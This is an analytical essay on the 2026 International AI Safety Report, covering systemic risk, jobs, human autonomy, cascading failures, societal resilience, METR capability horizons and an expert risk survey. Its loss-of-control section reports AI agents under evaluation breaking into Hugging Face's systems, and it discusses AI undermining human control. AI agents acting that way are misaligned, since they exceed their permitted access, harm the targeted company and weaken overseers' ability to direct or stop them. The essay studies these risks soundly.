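The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, covers two systemic risks, down from six in the first edition. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept labour market disruption and added risks to human autonomy. They dropped environmental harm, privacy and copyright, as well as bias, which the first edition had treated as a malfunction. They wanted to concentrate on the questions scientists understand least, and to complement broader assessments such as that of a new UN scientific panel.

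Bengio and colleagues do not mention market concentration in their note on the change, though they also removed it from the list of risks. Part of the topic reappears in the chapter on risk management, where reliance on a few models is one of ten challenges for policymakers. They still describe this reliance as a source of single points of failure, and they write that wider adoption has created more of them. But unlike the risks in the new edition, this challenge comes with no discussion of missing evidence or possible remedies.

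The passage does add one point to the 2025 account, which is that models from different companies may share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways. In the earlier example of ten organisations, splitting them between two models cut the chance of a total outage on a given day from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but only because the models failed independently. If half of each model's failures came from a shared flaw, both would be down on about 1 day in 200, fifty times as often, and a second supplier would give much less protection.

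The new focus is also an awkward fit for systemic risks, because the Report defines them as risks that do not come directly from AI capabilities. For example, the risk from a hospital's dependence on an ordinary, two-year-old model has little to do with frontier AI.

The UN General Assembly set up its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, so its assessment is not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven domains. One combines security, systems and the environment, and another combines human rights, information and democracy, so the panel has taken up at least some of what the International AI Safety Report dropped. The *Preliminary Report*'s central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to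 Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". These are roughly the two dangers that the Bletchley summit put first.

### Jobs

New national studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment. But other research found that, since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment had fallen among young US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. In the UK, firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

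Both sets of findings can be true. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of a country's workers and 10% of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by 0.2%. A national study could easily miss a change that small.

Research that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests why junior workers might suffer first. When a machine takes over the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work requires more skill, so pay rises but there are fewer jobs. If it instead takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, but for less pay. If AI mostly does the routine work that firms used to give to beginners, the first pattern would apply. Some workers have gained. Demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply.

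In these studies, "exposure" measures whether AI could affect the tasks in an occupation, and few researchers have data on whether firms use it. This makes it hard to distinguish AI's effect from that of anything else that may have discouraged firms from hiring beginners in the same occupations after 2022. The studies may also have come too early to find larger effects, since the share of US workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025.

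Bengio and colleagues add that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital but, as in the first edition, they do not trace the effects on the rest of the economy. They also do not discuss what happens to an occupation that stops training beginners. In ten or twenty years, it might have too few experienced people to check an AI system's work or take over when the system fails.

### Human autonomy

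Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Autonomy requires competence, which people may lose if AI does their thinking for them. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% less able to detect tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A survey of 666 people linked heavy use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but the participants rated themselves, and people who think less critically may use AI more.

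The section also covers AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Some have tens of millions of users. Several studies associate heavy use with loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that companions reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

The tumour study bears most directly on systemic failure. A hospital whose AI breaks down will depend on its doctors, who may be worse at the task than they were before the hospital adopted AI. If every hospital in a region uses the same model, a failure of that model will put them all in this position at once. But this is a single study of one skill, and it does not establish how quickly doctors would recover it.

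Bengio and colleagues give only a few sentences to what a loss of competence might do to a whole society. A footnote excludes passive loss of control from the section on loss of control and says that the autonomy section "partly" discusses similar scenarios. That section mentions that weaker skills could impair the oversight of AI in critical sectors, and that small losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. The second idea is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative view. Kasirzadeh is in the writing group, as is Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The report calls these possibilities "highly speculative". In the UK paper of 2023, the gradual handover to AI had been one of two main routes to losing control.

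### Failures that spread

Cascading and correlated failures now appear in several parts of the report, including the section on reliability, which covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that reviews scientific literature. A lead agent divides the question into parts and assigns each to another agent. If the lead agent misunderstands the question, its error passes to all the others, which is a small cascade. If the agents all run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake separately, and an agent that checks their work may miss it for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence of such failures in systems in use, but they expect the risk to grow as teams of agents become more common.

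Bengio and colleagues classify these failures as malfunctions. This makes sense when an agent is faulty, but it works less well for another of their examples, in which agents mismanage a shared resource because their individual interests conflict with the group's. They define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends, and every agent might be reliable in that sense while the group used up the resource.

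In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that the danger from an AI system depends partly on how important the systems around it are (its "criticality"), what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can operate an energy grid could do far more damage than a customer service chatbot. The same three factors would also affect how much damage an innocent mistake could do, but the section applies them only to AI that undermines human control.

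### Societal resilience

The fullest discussion of cascades is in the chapter on managing risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that some harms come from "cascading effects beyond any developers' control", so making each model safer cannot prevent them all. They therefore devote a section to societal resilience, the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A hospital that faces AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, could prepare in four ways:

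- **Resist:** It makes staff confirm their identity in two ways when they log in, so that fewer attacks succeed.
- **Absorb:** It divides its network into sections. When attackers get into one, the hospital can shut that section down and keep essential care going on backup systems.
- **Recover:** It restores its records from copies that it stores offline, without paying a ransom.
- **Adapt:** It reports the attack to a body that collects such reports, so that other hospitals can fix the same weakness.

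Only the first of these makes the initial failure less likely. The other three help even if nobody foresaw the cause, so they suit failures that start in one organisation and end in another. Bengio and colleagues use Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, to illustrate the difficulty. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

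There is little evidence that these measures would work against AI-related shocks. The examples come from earlier problems that did not involve AI, and hardly anyone has evaluated them for this purpose. The edition suggests retraining displaced workers as a way to recover from job losses, but the studies it cites found mixed results.

The examples also concentrate on attacks and false content. For a model that stops working, the main suggestion is to keep people involved so that they can maintain critical functions. This depends on people still having the necessary skills and noticing when AI is wrong. The evidence on tumours and on uncorrected mistakes gives some reason to doubt both.

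Everyone benefits from a more resilient society, so no single company has much reason to pay for one. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work on AI resilience, but the edition does not include a figure for resilience alone. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

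### AI capabilities by November 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, partly because agents could not work on their own for long. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

The main source for such figures is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then has AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

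METR's 27-hour figure is for a 50% success rate and the half-hour figure is for 80%, so the two aren't directly comparable. The February edition also gave a 50% horizon of just over two hours, and on that measure the increase is about twelvefold.

| | 80% success | 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 edition | 25 to 30 minutes | Just over 2 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | 5 to 6 hours (rough estimate) | Up to 27 hours |

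The rough estimate in the table assumes that the 50% horizon is still about five times the 80% one, as it was in the February edition. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the ratio may have changed too.

The edition's figures were already old when it appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the longest 50% horizon in January 2026 at about five hours. A model released soon afterwards reached about twelve hours, though the margin of error was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Bengio and colleagues had cited a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, a two-hour horizon in December 2025 would have grown to about six hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

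The trend is more certain than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would put METR's latest figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, still well above two hours.

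AI performs less well on ordinary work than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete, based on METR's results, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. METR also tested tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

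### The judgement on loss of control

One of the premises behind the February judgement is therefore much weaker. Bengio and colleagues listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do independently, but the best models now complete some checkable tasks with a length of 27 hours, more than three working days, about half the time. This alone does not overturn their conclusion, because they also thought that an AI system would need to combine several capabilities, tend to use them against people's wishes, and work in an environment that gave it the opportunity.

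In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three factors from the February edition.

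Whether current systems can cause loss of control now depends heavily on the definition. People stopped the agents, so the incident did not meet the February edition's requirement that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The panel defined loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents even today, although it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, a connection that the February edition barely makes.

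The February judgement did not cover passive loss of control, which does not require AI with a long time horizon. A hospital can come to depend on a system that only sorts its patients' test results. Longer horizons could still make such dependence grow faster, because people can delegate larger tasks and check them less often. For this kind of risk, the success rate on ordinary work and the number of organisations that delegate work despite the errors matter more than the best result on a test.

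### How experts ranked the risks

A separate study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), compared systemic risks directly with others. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks for the following five years.

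If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts expected the most severe harm from these five:

- dangerous AI capabilities
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- centralisation of power
- false information

The study has no single category for systemic risk, but three of its top five risks are systemic in a broad sense, because competition, centralised power and false information concern how societies develop and use AI more than what one model can do. Competition and dangerous capabilities had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a higher chance of catastrophe (21.5%, against 16.6% for competition).

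The experts also considered a future with practical safety measures. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last two were not among the five most severe risks in the first scenario, which suggests the experts thought them relatively hard to reduce. The International AI Safety Report had dropped environmental harm four months before the study came out.

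The percentages cover different kinds of catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and a large fall in share prices could meet the financial one without endangering civilisation. The percentages are also averages of the experts' personal beliefs. Several of these experts, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, had helped to write the second edition of the International AI Safety Report.

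The experts rated each risk separately, so the study cannot show how the risks might combine. Even with safety measures, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other nineteen more than 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be above 77% if the risks were independent, but it could be little more than 10% if they were different descriptions of the same few events.
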